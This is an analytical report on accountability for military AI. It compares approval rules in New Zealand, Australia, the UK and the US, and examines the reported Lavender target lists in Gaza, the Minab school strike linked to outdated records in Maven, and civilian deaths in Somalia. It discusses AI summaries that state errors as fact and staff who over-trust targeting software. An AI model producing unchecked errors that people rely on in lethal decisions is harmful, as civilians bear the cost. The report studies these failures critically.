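| United States | Senior Pentagon officials | Certain autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Before development and before fielding | The Deputy Secretary of Defense |

### One intelligence summary under four sets of rules

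Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise 40 public reports about a foreign port, along with the analyst's own unclassified notes. The summary states that a warship sailed on Tuesday, but the only report that mentioned it said it was due to sail. The example uses unclassified material because New Zealand's guidance bans staff from putting classified or otherwise sensitive information into AI tools.

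In New Zealand, the analyst needs approval to enter the notes, then must check the summary and get approval to use it in a briefing. The Deputy Secretary could ask where the claim about Tuesday came from and refuse to approve it until someone finds the source. The ministry must also label the summary as AI-generated.

In Australia, the Accountable Officer for a summarising tool decides in advance how analysts should check its output. The officer may require analysts to compare every claim with its source, or may let them put a summary straight into a briefing. No senior official has to see each individual summary.

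The UK Ministry of Defence's directive excludes common office tools such as Copilot when the material they produce carries little risk, but includes tools that support military decisions. If the directive applies, someone at the right level has approved this use of the tool, and the summary must state that AI helped to produce it. Such a statement would have been useful in the West Midlands case, where the police report did not mention Copilot, but it would not stop the false sentence from reaching a commander.

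The American directive does not cover the summary, because the summary is not a weapon. But suppose that in wartime a commander reads it and launches an autonomous drone to find and attack the warship. Senior Pentagon officials approved the drone before development and again before fielding, under rules that require tests in realistic conditions, but they do not approve this launch or see the summary. One false sentence in the summary could lead the drone to search the wrong stretch of sea, even if the drone works as they expected.

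Output approval gives someone a chance to catch that sentence, but system approval is better at finding a fault that recurs. If 5 per cent of the model's summaries describe planned events as completed, an official who reads one summary has a 5 per cent chance of seeing the fault. Testers who check 100 summaries have a 99.4 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95^100), if the errors are independent. They can get the tool fixed before anyone relies on it.

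### When responsibility passes to another officer

A military system may stay in service long after the officer who bought it has moved to another post. Australia's Accountable Officer therefore changes as a system moves between stages, such as from acquisition into service. Before each transfer, the outgoing officer must explain the system's risks, limits and controls, and the department must document the transfer. Officials remain accountable for their earlier decisions, so an inquiry into a faulty system could question both the person who bought it and the person now in charge.

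The Australian settings do not cover cases where the new officer considers the risk too high and refuses to take over. If that officer cannot refuse in practice, accepting the risk is another form of nominal approval.

Under British rules, the outgoing senior officer in a transfer must make sure that the receiving organisation has proper lines of accountability, and the incoming officer must understand and accept the risk. The ministry must also re-examine human control when the context of use changes, even if the software stays the same. This would happen, for instance, if a unit started using the port summaries to choose targets.

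The software can also change while its purpose stays the same. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn that an update or retraining can alter a weapon's behaviour after its legal review. Directive 3000.09 requires new testing when a weapon's operating state changes, including through machine learning.

When work is delegated, the person who does it may have neither the rank nor the resources to change the system. In Australia, Accountable Officers can delegate authority but remain accountable. This gives some protection against the moral crumple zone, because a senior officer cannot avoid blame by giving the work to a junior one. The British directive also states that responsibility for an AI system's behaviour does not rest solely with its operator. Junior staff can still face blame, since the Australian settings hold all officials accountable for their own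 contributions.

Blycha and colleagues propose a digital register to enforce these arrangements. A transfer of accountability would take effect when the register recorded it, and each delegation could only narrow the authority it passed on. Software would block any act outside that authority or refer it to a named commander. This could prevent a system from acting on permissions the responsible officer never gave. But someone would still have to turn a commander's intentions into precise rules. Blycha and colleagues also list empirical testing of their design among the open questions.

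### Who can set the requirement aside

The US Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second most senior official, can waive the senior weapons review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not remove the requirement to design weapons to allow appropriate human judgment. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Until the end of 2029, an earlier act also requires annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

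The British directive allows "tailoring" for AI systems that cannot meet all its requirements. Someone must assess and manage the extra risk, but the tailoring clause does not name an official who must approve the departure. The directive's cover note also describes many of the requirements as an ideal end state and calls for teams that cannot yet meet them to plan how they will.

Australia's settings contain no waiver, but officers rarely need one because the Accountable Officer chooses the controls. An officer who decides that nobody needs to check individual summaries may be complying with the policy, so there is no exception to report. A formal waiver is easier to trace than this kind of discretion. If the Pentagon fields a drone without the usual review, the waiver shows who decided to skip it.

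*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a White House order on AI in national security, lets agencies make exceptions for contractors that repeatedly act against its policies. Each exception can last no more than a year, and the agency's head must personally report it to presidential advisers within 30 days.

### What changed at the Pentagon in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing military targets, but did not announce the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the chapter, a human currently initiates actions, but the military may move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A human would then monitor the AI's actions instead of approving them first.

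The doctrine also suggests that the speed of warfare may require completely autonomous systems, though it warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. These statements are compatible with the doctrine because the official described current systems and the new chapter concerns future ones. But the assurance that a human is in the loop covers only the decisions the Pentagon considers critical.

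On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year. The memorandum criticises previous administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but does not cite the weapons review as an example. It also calls for rigorous testing and keeps commanders accountable for respecting the law and civil liberties. It does not state whether the update should make the senior review stricter or looser.

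Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum favours faster adoption, but it does not itself abolish the weapons review or anyone's power to refuse approval.

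Blycha and colleagues reported in November 2026 that no public evidence showed whether the Pentagon had issued the updated directive. The law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, but outsiders may not see that notice. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest publicly known version.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points to disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means and favours an update over a complete rewrite. An update that narrowed the definition would send fewer weapons to senior review, even if the Pentagon kept the same approvers.

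The Pentagon is also creating a command to expand its use of drones and other unmanned systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent does not report any change to how autonomous weapons are approved, so it is unclear whether the new command will have a role in the reviews.

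### What a record of responsibility can show

These rules make it easier to find out who was responsible for a system. New Zealand's guidance should allow an investigator to identify who approved the use of an AI summary. In the American review, four senior offices give a total of six approvals for each weapon that passes both stages. In Australia, the transfer records should show who was accountable for a system when it entered service.

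A record of who approved a system may be of little use in investigating a particular attack. Blycha and colleagues describe an inquiry into civilian deaths that cannot establish who authorised the attack, under which orders and on what data. Investigators could not learn this from the weapon's approvals, because officials gave them before the attack. They would also need the commander's orders and a log of the information the commander received.

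Someone must also be able to hold the named official to account. Australia's settings list parliamentary committees, the auditor-general and an inspector-general for intelligence among the bodies that oversee defence. In the UK, the executive board of each major defence organisation sends an annual assurance statement to the second permanent under-secretary, who works in the same ministry. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes an ethics panel with members from academia, industry and civil society, which had met ten times. However, the second part of JSP 936, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for teams that develop military AI. This makes it difficult for outsiders to check how the ministry rates a project.

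The risk rating may depend too heavily on human review. The British directive bases the level of approval on residual risk, the risk that remains if all controls work as intended. Suppose an AI tool makes 100 dangerous errors in 10,000 summaries, and the risk assessment assumes that a reviewer will catch all but five. If the reviewer catches only 60, then 40 get through. By overestimating the reviewer, the ministry could give the project too low a rating and send it to a less senior approver.

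### Delay, workarounds and systems officers cannot inspect

Approving AI outputs can take more time than a senior official has. If 50 New Zealand staff each wanted to use four outputs a day, and their Deputy Secretary spent five minutes approving each one, the approvals would take 16.7 hours a day. In one hour, the Deputy Secretary could approve only 12 of the 200 outputs. These figures are illustrative, but the requirement seems better suited to occasional trials than to everyday use of Copilot Chat.

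Staff who face a long wait for approval may stop asking for it. An analyst could use an AI tool privately and rewrite the answer in their own words, leaving no record for an investigator. The guidance requires staff to label AI-generated information, but labelling relies on their honesty, just as asking for approval does. An easier process for low-risk uses would reduce the temptation to hide them, although the West Midlands search for an old fixture would have seemed low-risk too.

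System approval causes fewer daily delays, but it can hold up an entire weapon or software project. NSPM-11 blames bureaucracy for slow adoption without saying how long the weapons reviews take or which projects they delayed, so it is weak evidence that the reviews are too slow. A waiver already exists for urgent military needs, so delay alone is not a strong reason to abolish the reviews.

Responsible AI Senior Officers also need time and staff to do their work. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) record that the officers were still working out how to find resources and fit AI checks into existing procedures. By 2025 every major organisation in the ministry had appointed such an officer, according to UK Defence Journal. The appointments alone do not show that these officers have enough support to stop a risky project.

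Even a well-resourced officer may be unable to inspect the AI model. JSP 936 accepts that it can be impossible to explain an individual machine-learning decision in terms people can understand, and relies on testing to establish how well the system performs. Testing is a reasonable basis for approving a system, because an officer can judge a tested error rate without knowing the cause of every error. It helps less with approving a single output, because the approver needs to know whether that output is wrong.

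Test results are also less useful when the test conditions differ from those in which the system will be used. A model that accurately summarises peacetime shipping reports may perform badly when an enemy plants false ones. The directive requires teams to define the conditions in which a system should work and to analyse threats to it, but teams cannot foresee every tactic an enemy might use.

Officers may depend on a supplier for much of this evidence. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the ministry does not expect suppliers to appoint their own Responsible AI Senior Officers, though many have similar roles. The directive lets suppliers limit what they reveal for reasons of security, privacy or intellectual property, and recommends other ways to understand a system sufficiently. An officer who still cannot do so should be able to refuse the system, because otherwise they would have to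 answer for risks that only the supplier can assess.

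## Israeli officers and the Lavender target lists

Defence rules in New Zealand and the United States differ over whether officials approve a system or its individual outputs. In Gaza in late 2023, the Israeli military reportedly did both. It approved an AI system that suggested people to kill, and intelligence officers then approved each target, in some cases after about 20 seconds.

This account comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war spoke to Abraham anonymously. The Israeli military denies much of what they said.

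### What the officers described

According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military trained Lavender on data about known members, and the system looked for other people with similar characteristics.

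A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a machine similar to Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious behaviour include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses, which civilians fleeing a war may also do.

A second system, the Gospel, suggested buildings and other structures as targets. The military said the system found enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics called it unproven, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on media reports, lists the family homes of suspected militants among the Gospel's targets. Less is known about how the Gospel works or how officers checked its results.

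The officers told Abraham that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long investigation of each one. After Hamas led the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it used Lavender to find them. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

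About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each rating. Before approving a suspected junior militant as a target, they only had to check that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

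A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on this check and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The military still had to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill before carrying it out.

### The military's denial and later evidence

The Guardian reported both the officers' accounts and a response from Israel's military, the IDF. The IDF said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed fighters it could attack. Its directives require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful, and commanders to weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. The IDF also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one.

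Much of the IDF's account is compatible with the officers'. The IDF mostly describes what its directives require, whereas the officers describe what they did. A directive that requires independent checks does not prove that officers under pressure carried them out. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts are partly consistent and differ mainly on what happened after the software produced its results.

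The military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with its own officers' public statements. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or one built on the same technology. The presentation predates the war, so it is evidence that such a tool existed, but not of how officers used it after October 2023.

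Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military had a tool with the functions of "Where's Daddy?", which alerts officers when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home, but it could not document when and where the military used any of these tools, or how much other intelligence the officers considered. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that the evidence suggests the IDF emphasised speed over accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

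Later research has often repeated the reported figures. For instance, *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a 2026 paper on AI and authoritarianism, lists a 10 per cent error margin among Lavender's features. The sample behind this figure remains unpublished, so repeating it does not make it more certain.

The officers' accounts also partly conflict about timing. One told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, it ended at about the time the army gave officers general permission to rely on Lavender. Another officer said the military added everyone marked by Lavender to its tracking systems a few weeks into the war. The officers may have worked in different units or remembered dates differently, but the disagreement leaves it unclear how many people the military attacked after the 20-second check.

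### What the reported numbers can show

Spending only 20 seconds on each person made it possible to approve a list of 37,000 people quickly. The reviews would take about 206 hours in total, so a team of 100 officers could finish in about two hours. If each review took 30 minutes, the same team would need about 23 eight-hour days.

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, there would be about 3,700 errors. Even a random sample would leave that number uncertain. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate would be about 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

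These figures illustrate the scale of the reported process, but they are not counts of reviews, errors or strikes. The list changed constantly and peaked at 37,000. The 20-second figure came from one officer's description of his own work, and nobody has published how many people were reviewed that way. The army may also have drawn its sample when Lavender was using a different threshold, so the error rate at the peak could have been higher or lower.

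It is also unclear what counted as an error. Abraham writes that the staff checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, but Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and one officer said the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff counted such people as correctly marked, more than 10 per cent of the list may have been civilians.

Counting the people wrongly marked would not show how many civilians died. Some marked people were never attacked, while a strike on a correctly identified militant could kill his family and neighbours. Officers also described strikes on homes that the intended target had already left.

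One argument for relying on Lavender is that a person might have made more mistakes. B. told Abraham he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His concern is reasonable, but no published comparison shows how often officers made mistakes using the older, slower process. The number of targets also matters, because at the same 10 per cent error rate, a list of 50 senior commanders would contain five errors, compared with 3,700 on the longer list.

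### Who controlled the list

The rating threshold determined how many people Lavender put forward. Unit 8200's head of AI said in his presentation that people set this threshold, and he offered this as evidence of human control. B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, the military attacked at a lower threshold, and that this broader definition at times brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

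Lowering the threshold usually increases the error rate as well as the length of the list, because the people added look less like known militants. Suppose the system marks 20,000 people at a high threshold, 8 per cent of them wrongly. A lower threshold adds another 17,000, 20 per cent of them wrongly. The list now contains 5,000 errors instead of 1,600, and its error rate has risen to 13.5 per cent. An officer who checks only whether each person is a man could not notice the change.

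The people who chose the training data influenced the target lists even earlier. If they labelled a civil defence worker as a Hamas operative, Lavender could learn to associate that person's ordinary pattern of calls with militants. Other civilians with similar patterns would then receive higher ratings, whatever threshold the officers later chose.

The military also limited how many civilians a strike could kill. Two officers said it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks. B. said the limit later fell to five, which made many attacks difficult because families were at home, and then rose again. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually.

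The limit could prevent a strike only if the estimate of civilians was accurate. According to officers quoted by Abraham, software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half the neighbourhood was thought to have left, a house with ten residents would count as having five. A strike could then satisfy a limit of five civilian deaths even if all ten residents were still at home, or if other families had taken shelter there.

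Officers below senior command also held some of this control. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision, but it had not required a high-ranking officer to make it. An investigation limited to the most senior officers, or to those who approved individual targets, could miss him.

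### What an officer could find in 20 seconds

Listening to a target's voice could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but not whether a man was a fighter, a police officer or someone who shared a militant's name. B. said the most common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. The check would not catch this error because the new user's voice was also male.

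Suppose one in ten of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women. An officer who identified every woman correctly would remove 370 errors and approve the other 3,330. In this example, the check fails mainly because it tests the person's sex rather than whether they were marked correctly, so even an officer with no automation bias would make the same mistakes.

A useful check would have required more information as well as more time. An officer might have compared recent calls with older recordings to see whether the phone had changed hands, or looked for evidence that the person had taken part in military activity. The officers said they were not required to examine the raw intelligence, but they did not say they were forbidden to. They also said the army expected them to treat Lavender's result much like an order, which would have discouraged them from looking for reasons to reject it.

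B.'s workload suggests that the 20-second check was partly a procedural choice. If "dozens" meant 60 people a day, he spent only 20 minutes a day on these checks. An eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes per person, though he probably had other duties. Another officer defended the arrangement, arguing that only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time.

### Who would answer for a wrongful strike

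The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take all feasible precautions, including verifying the target. Human Rights Watch points out that the law also presumes people are civilians. It argues that forces would violate the law, and might commit war crimes, if they acted on Lavender's results without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians.

An officer who approves a strike can therefore be responsible for failing to verify the target. Following a procedure that requires only a voice check would not necessarily excuse the officer, because the legal test is what was feasible. Whether a longer check was feasible would depend on the officer's other work and the intelligence available. The IDF is right that a court should judge a strike by what commanders knew beforehand and not by its results, but the commanders in this case reportedly knew about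 the 10 per cent error rate.

According to Altiorem's summary, Andersin (2025) concludes in *The use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the law of targeting* that commanders remain responsible for deciding whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, whatever an AI system contributes. Dorsey (2025) argues that they must take precautions before and during that assessment. On this view, keeping expected civilian deaths below a fixed limit cannot make up for failing to verify the target.

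Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for war crimes by forces under their control if they knew or had reason to know about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A commander who ordered the use of an inadequate check could also be directly responsible. In either case, a wrong target is not enough to prove a crime, because a prosecutor would have to show the required state of mind. An officer who honestly believed that the target was a fighter might not have it.

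It is unclear whether knowing about a 10 per cent error rate would be enough for a conviction. An officer approving one target could point out that the person was probably a militant, but a commander approving thousands would know that some were almost certainly not. The commander therefore had better reason to expect wrongful strikes, even though the officer's approval led more directly to each death. Israel would also be responsible for unlawful attacks by its forces, whether or not a court convicted anyone.

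Investigators would need to know who died and why the military chose that person. The officers told Abraham that, to save time, the army stopped checking the results of strikes on people AI had marked as junior militants. They often did not know whether the target had died or how many civilians had been killed. The IDF says it investigates exceptional incidents thoroughly, but without a check after each strike, it may never learn that it killed the wrong man.

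## The American strike on the school in Minab

The Israeli officers who used Lavender reportedly had about 20 seconds to check each person it marked. Before American missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, specialists at several stages could have questioned the target, but they appear to have relied on the same outdated record, which still described the school as part of a military base.

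### What happened at the school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during lessons. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall had separated the school from the compound for about ten years, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

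President Trump at first blamed Iran. But weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

In March the New York Times reported a military inquiry's preliminary finding that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had produced the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) described this as the Pentagon accepting responsibility, but the US had still not done so publicly in September. That month, officials involved in the inquiry gave Bloomberg a fuller account, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

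Counts of the dead vary. In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). It consisted of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV gives 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). The Iranian newspaper Kayhan also gives 168, including about 120 pupils, in *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود* ("The Pentagon knew of America's role in the first hours of the Minab attack").

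These counts are nearly the same for children and differ mainly for adults. In March, ARY News gave a much higher figure of 168 pupils and 14 teachers, but it may have mistaken the total for the number of pupils.

### From an intelligence record to a launch

The American military calls the steps from identifying a target to attacking it the "kill chain". Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all take part.

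Former officials quoted in Semafor's article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the Minab compound was probably a "deliberate target", one that the military selects in advance. Central Command keeps a list of such targets, which the US has compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. If anyone had identified the site as a school, it would have come off the list.

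Before an operation, staff choose targets that suit its objectives. They now do much of this work in the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines data from more than 150 sources and can suggest targets, help rank them and match them with munitions. It also uses large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents. Albergotti does not report that Claude handled any information about the school.

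The Minab site entered Maven with its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers normally check again that each target is legitimate. If something seems wrong, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images for changes. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. A commander then approves the strike and a crew launches the missiles.

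The commander's approval is output approval because it concerns a particular target. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 concerns certain weapons rather than individual targets, so it would not have caught a mistake about the school. The autonomous weapons treaty that governments were discussing at the United Nations in November 2026 would not have caught it either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the UN's definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which excludes Maven.

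### The failures that officials described

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed a series of smaller decisions, not one catastrophic mistake. They spoke anonymously and could share only part of what they knew, so outsiders cannot yet compare their account with the inquiry's report.

The military's information about the site was years out of date. Commercial satellite images show new walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently complete by 2017. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

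Bloomberg reported that at least one American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. Someone who reviewed the target in 2026 could therefore have read its entry in the main database carefully and still not learned what the analyst had recorded.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials said the order for such an attack left less time to finalise targets.

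Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, which map where civilians are and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to them. People with direct knowledge of the cuts said staff numbers across several teams fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

No one from a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were not required, though they had become routine in recent years. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

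Officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven. These staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but officials did not know why they expected this. Someone who expects such warnings may take their absence as a sign that the record is sound. This kind of automation bias leads to errors of omission.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. They added that staff who use tools like Maven often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract. The software could therefore have worked as Palantir promised while officers relied on it for a check it did not perform.

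After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already found some anomalies. This suggests an automatic check was feasible, but not that Palantir had promised one before the war. The new feature could also make staff even less inclined to check for themselves.

### Whether humans or AI were to blame

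In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add that information to the targeting database. Reuters reported that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake because it can take in far more information.

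By September, officials in the Pentagon's inquiry were listing overreliance on AI among the causes. Their account is better evidence of what happened at Minab than that of Albergotti's sources, because they investigated it directly. Albergotti spoke to former officers and people who knew about parts of the campaign, and much of what they told him concerns how the military normally handles a target. But both groups were mostly anonymous, so readers cannot judge whether some of them wanted to protect colleagues or the technology.

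The two accounts conflict less than Albergotti's headline implies. In both, people classified the site as military and failed to correct the record. The September officials said staff had trusted Maven to detect outdated information, and trusting a machine too much is a human mistake. They did not claim that Maven had invented the target or misread a photograph. Albergotti also quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, who warned that this kind of trust risked "short-circuiting critical human review".

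The one remaining disagreement between the accounts is whether officers who relied less on Maven would have spared the school. If the compound had been on the target list for years, as Albergotti's sources thought likely, then slower reviews had also failed to remove it, which supports their view that less reliance on Maven would not have helped. But a reviewer who knew that Maven did not check for old intelligence might have asked for a current satellite image. The unpublished report may show whether anyone considered asking for one.

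### Several reviewers who rely on one record

A process with six reviewers seems much safer than a process with one. It is safer only if the reviewers can notice different things.

Suppose a target list includes a school by mistake, and each of six reviewers has an even chance of noticing. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.5^6, or 1.6 per cent. But suppose they all read the same record, and in 80 per cent of such cases it contains nothing to suggest a school. Then no reviewer can notice the mistake in those cases, and each has an even chance in the other 20 per cent.

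The chance that every reviewer misses the mistake is q + (1 − q) × m^n, where q is the chance that the record contains no clue, m is the chance that a reviewer misses a clue that is there, and n is the number of reviewers. The table's last column adds one person who looks at a new satellite image and spots half of all mistaken targets, whatever the record contains.

| Reviewers | All miss it, if their mistakes are independent | All miss it, if they read the same record | All miss it, if one more person checks a new image |
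|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 82.5% | 41% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 80% | 40% |

With these illustrative figures, five extra reviewers of the same record reduce the chance of a missed error only from 90 to 80 per cent. One person with a new image reduces it from 80 to 40 per cent. Statisticians call mistakes that tend to occur together "correlated errors".

Different specialists may also take the same fact for granted. A lawyer might ask whether the law permits an attack on a Revolutionary Guard facility, a weapons planner might ask which missile would destroy it, and a commander might ask whether the military advantage justifies the risk to civilians. All three could answer correctly and the missile would still hit a school, because each assumed the record described the site accurately.

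The civilian-harm team might have been more useful than another reviewer of the target record, because its job was to find out who lived and worked nearby. The analyst's 2019 note was also an independent check. It was correct but did not reach the database that informed targeting. Similarly, in the West Midlands case, commanders repeated the claim about a nonexistent football match because nobody checked it against a fixture list.

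AI can make correlated errors less likely by comparing an old record with new images, which gives reviewers a second source. It can also make such errors more likely if it only passes the record on, because a clear display alongside 150 other streams of data may suggest that someone has already checked the record against them. An officer using Maven might reasonably have assumed that the system had made that check.

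### What 1,000 targets in 24 hours can show

Hitting 1,000 targets in 24 hours means hitting one every 86 seconds on average. That average doesn't measure how long officers had to approve each target, because the military had prepared many of the targets years earlier and its reviewers could work on different targets at the same time.

When targets move through review at a steady rate, the average review time equals the interval between completed reviews multiplied by the number of targets under review at once. If the military reviewed 100 targets at a time, it could spend 2.4 hours on each and still finish one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could also have started well before the first missile was fired.

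If one named commander had personally approved all 1,000 targets, working 16 hours a day without breaks for the two days before the attack, they would have had less than two minutes for each. Several commanders could have divided the targets between them. One could also have approved the whole list with a single signature, which would have been quicker but left little opportunity to examine any one site.

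Bloomberg reported officials as saying that Maven had cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes. That preparation included assessing how the targets suited the operation's objectives, but it was only one part of the targeting process, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

The number of targets still matters because, as with the Lavender lists, a longer list contains more mistakes at the same error rate. Albergotti, who is fairly optimistic about military AI, also worries that automation could allow deadly errors on a larger scale.

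### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Project Maven had supported American operations for years before the war on Iran. Its early computer vision models detected people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google was the first technology partner, but left in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir took its place.

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, studied what happened in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017 (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Airwars had tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so it could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny reports the main figures from the version of the report that Airwars published with The Intercept.

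| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row is calculated from the first two. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, then 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this calculation, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came with the increase in strikes, and about 19 with the rise in deaths per strike.

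The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). This rise is uncertain, because a difference of that size could easily arise by chance if each strike's outcome were independent.

American policy also changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians, but the administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased strikes and civilian deaths even without AI.

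The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not. The Intercept acknowledges that proving AI's role in enough cases is almost impossible. It concludes only that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven caused the additional deaths. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

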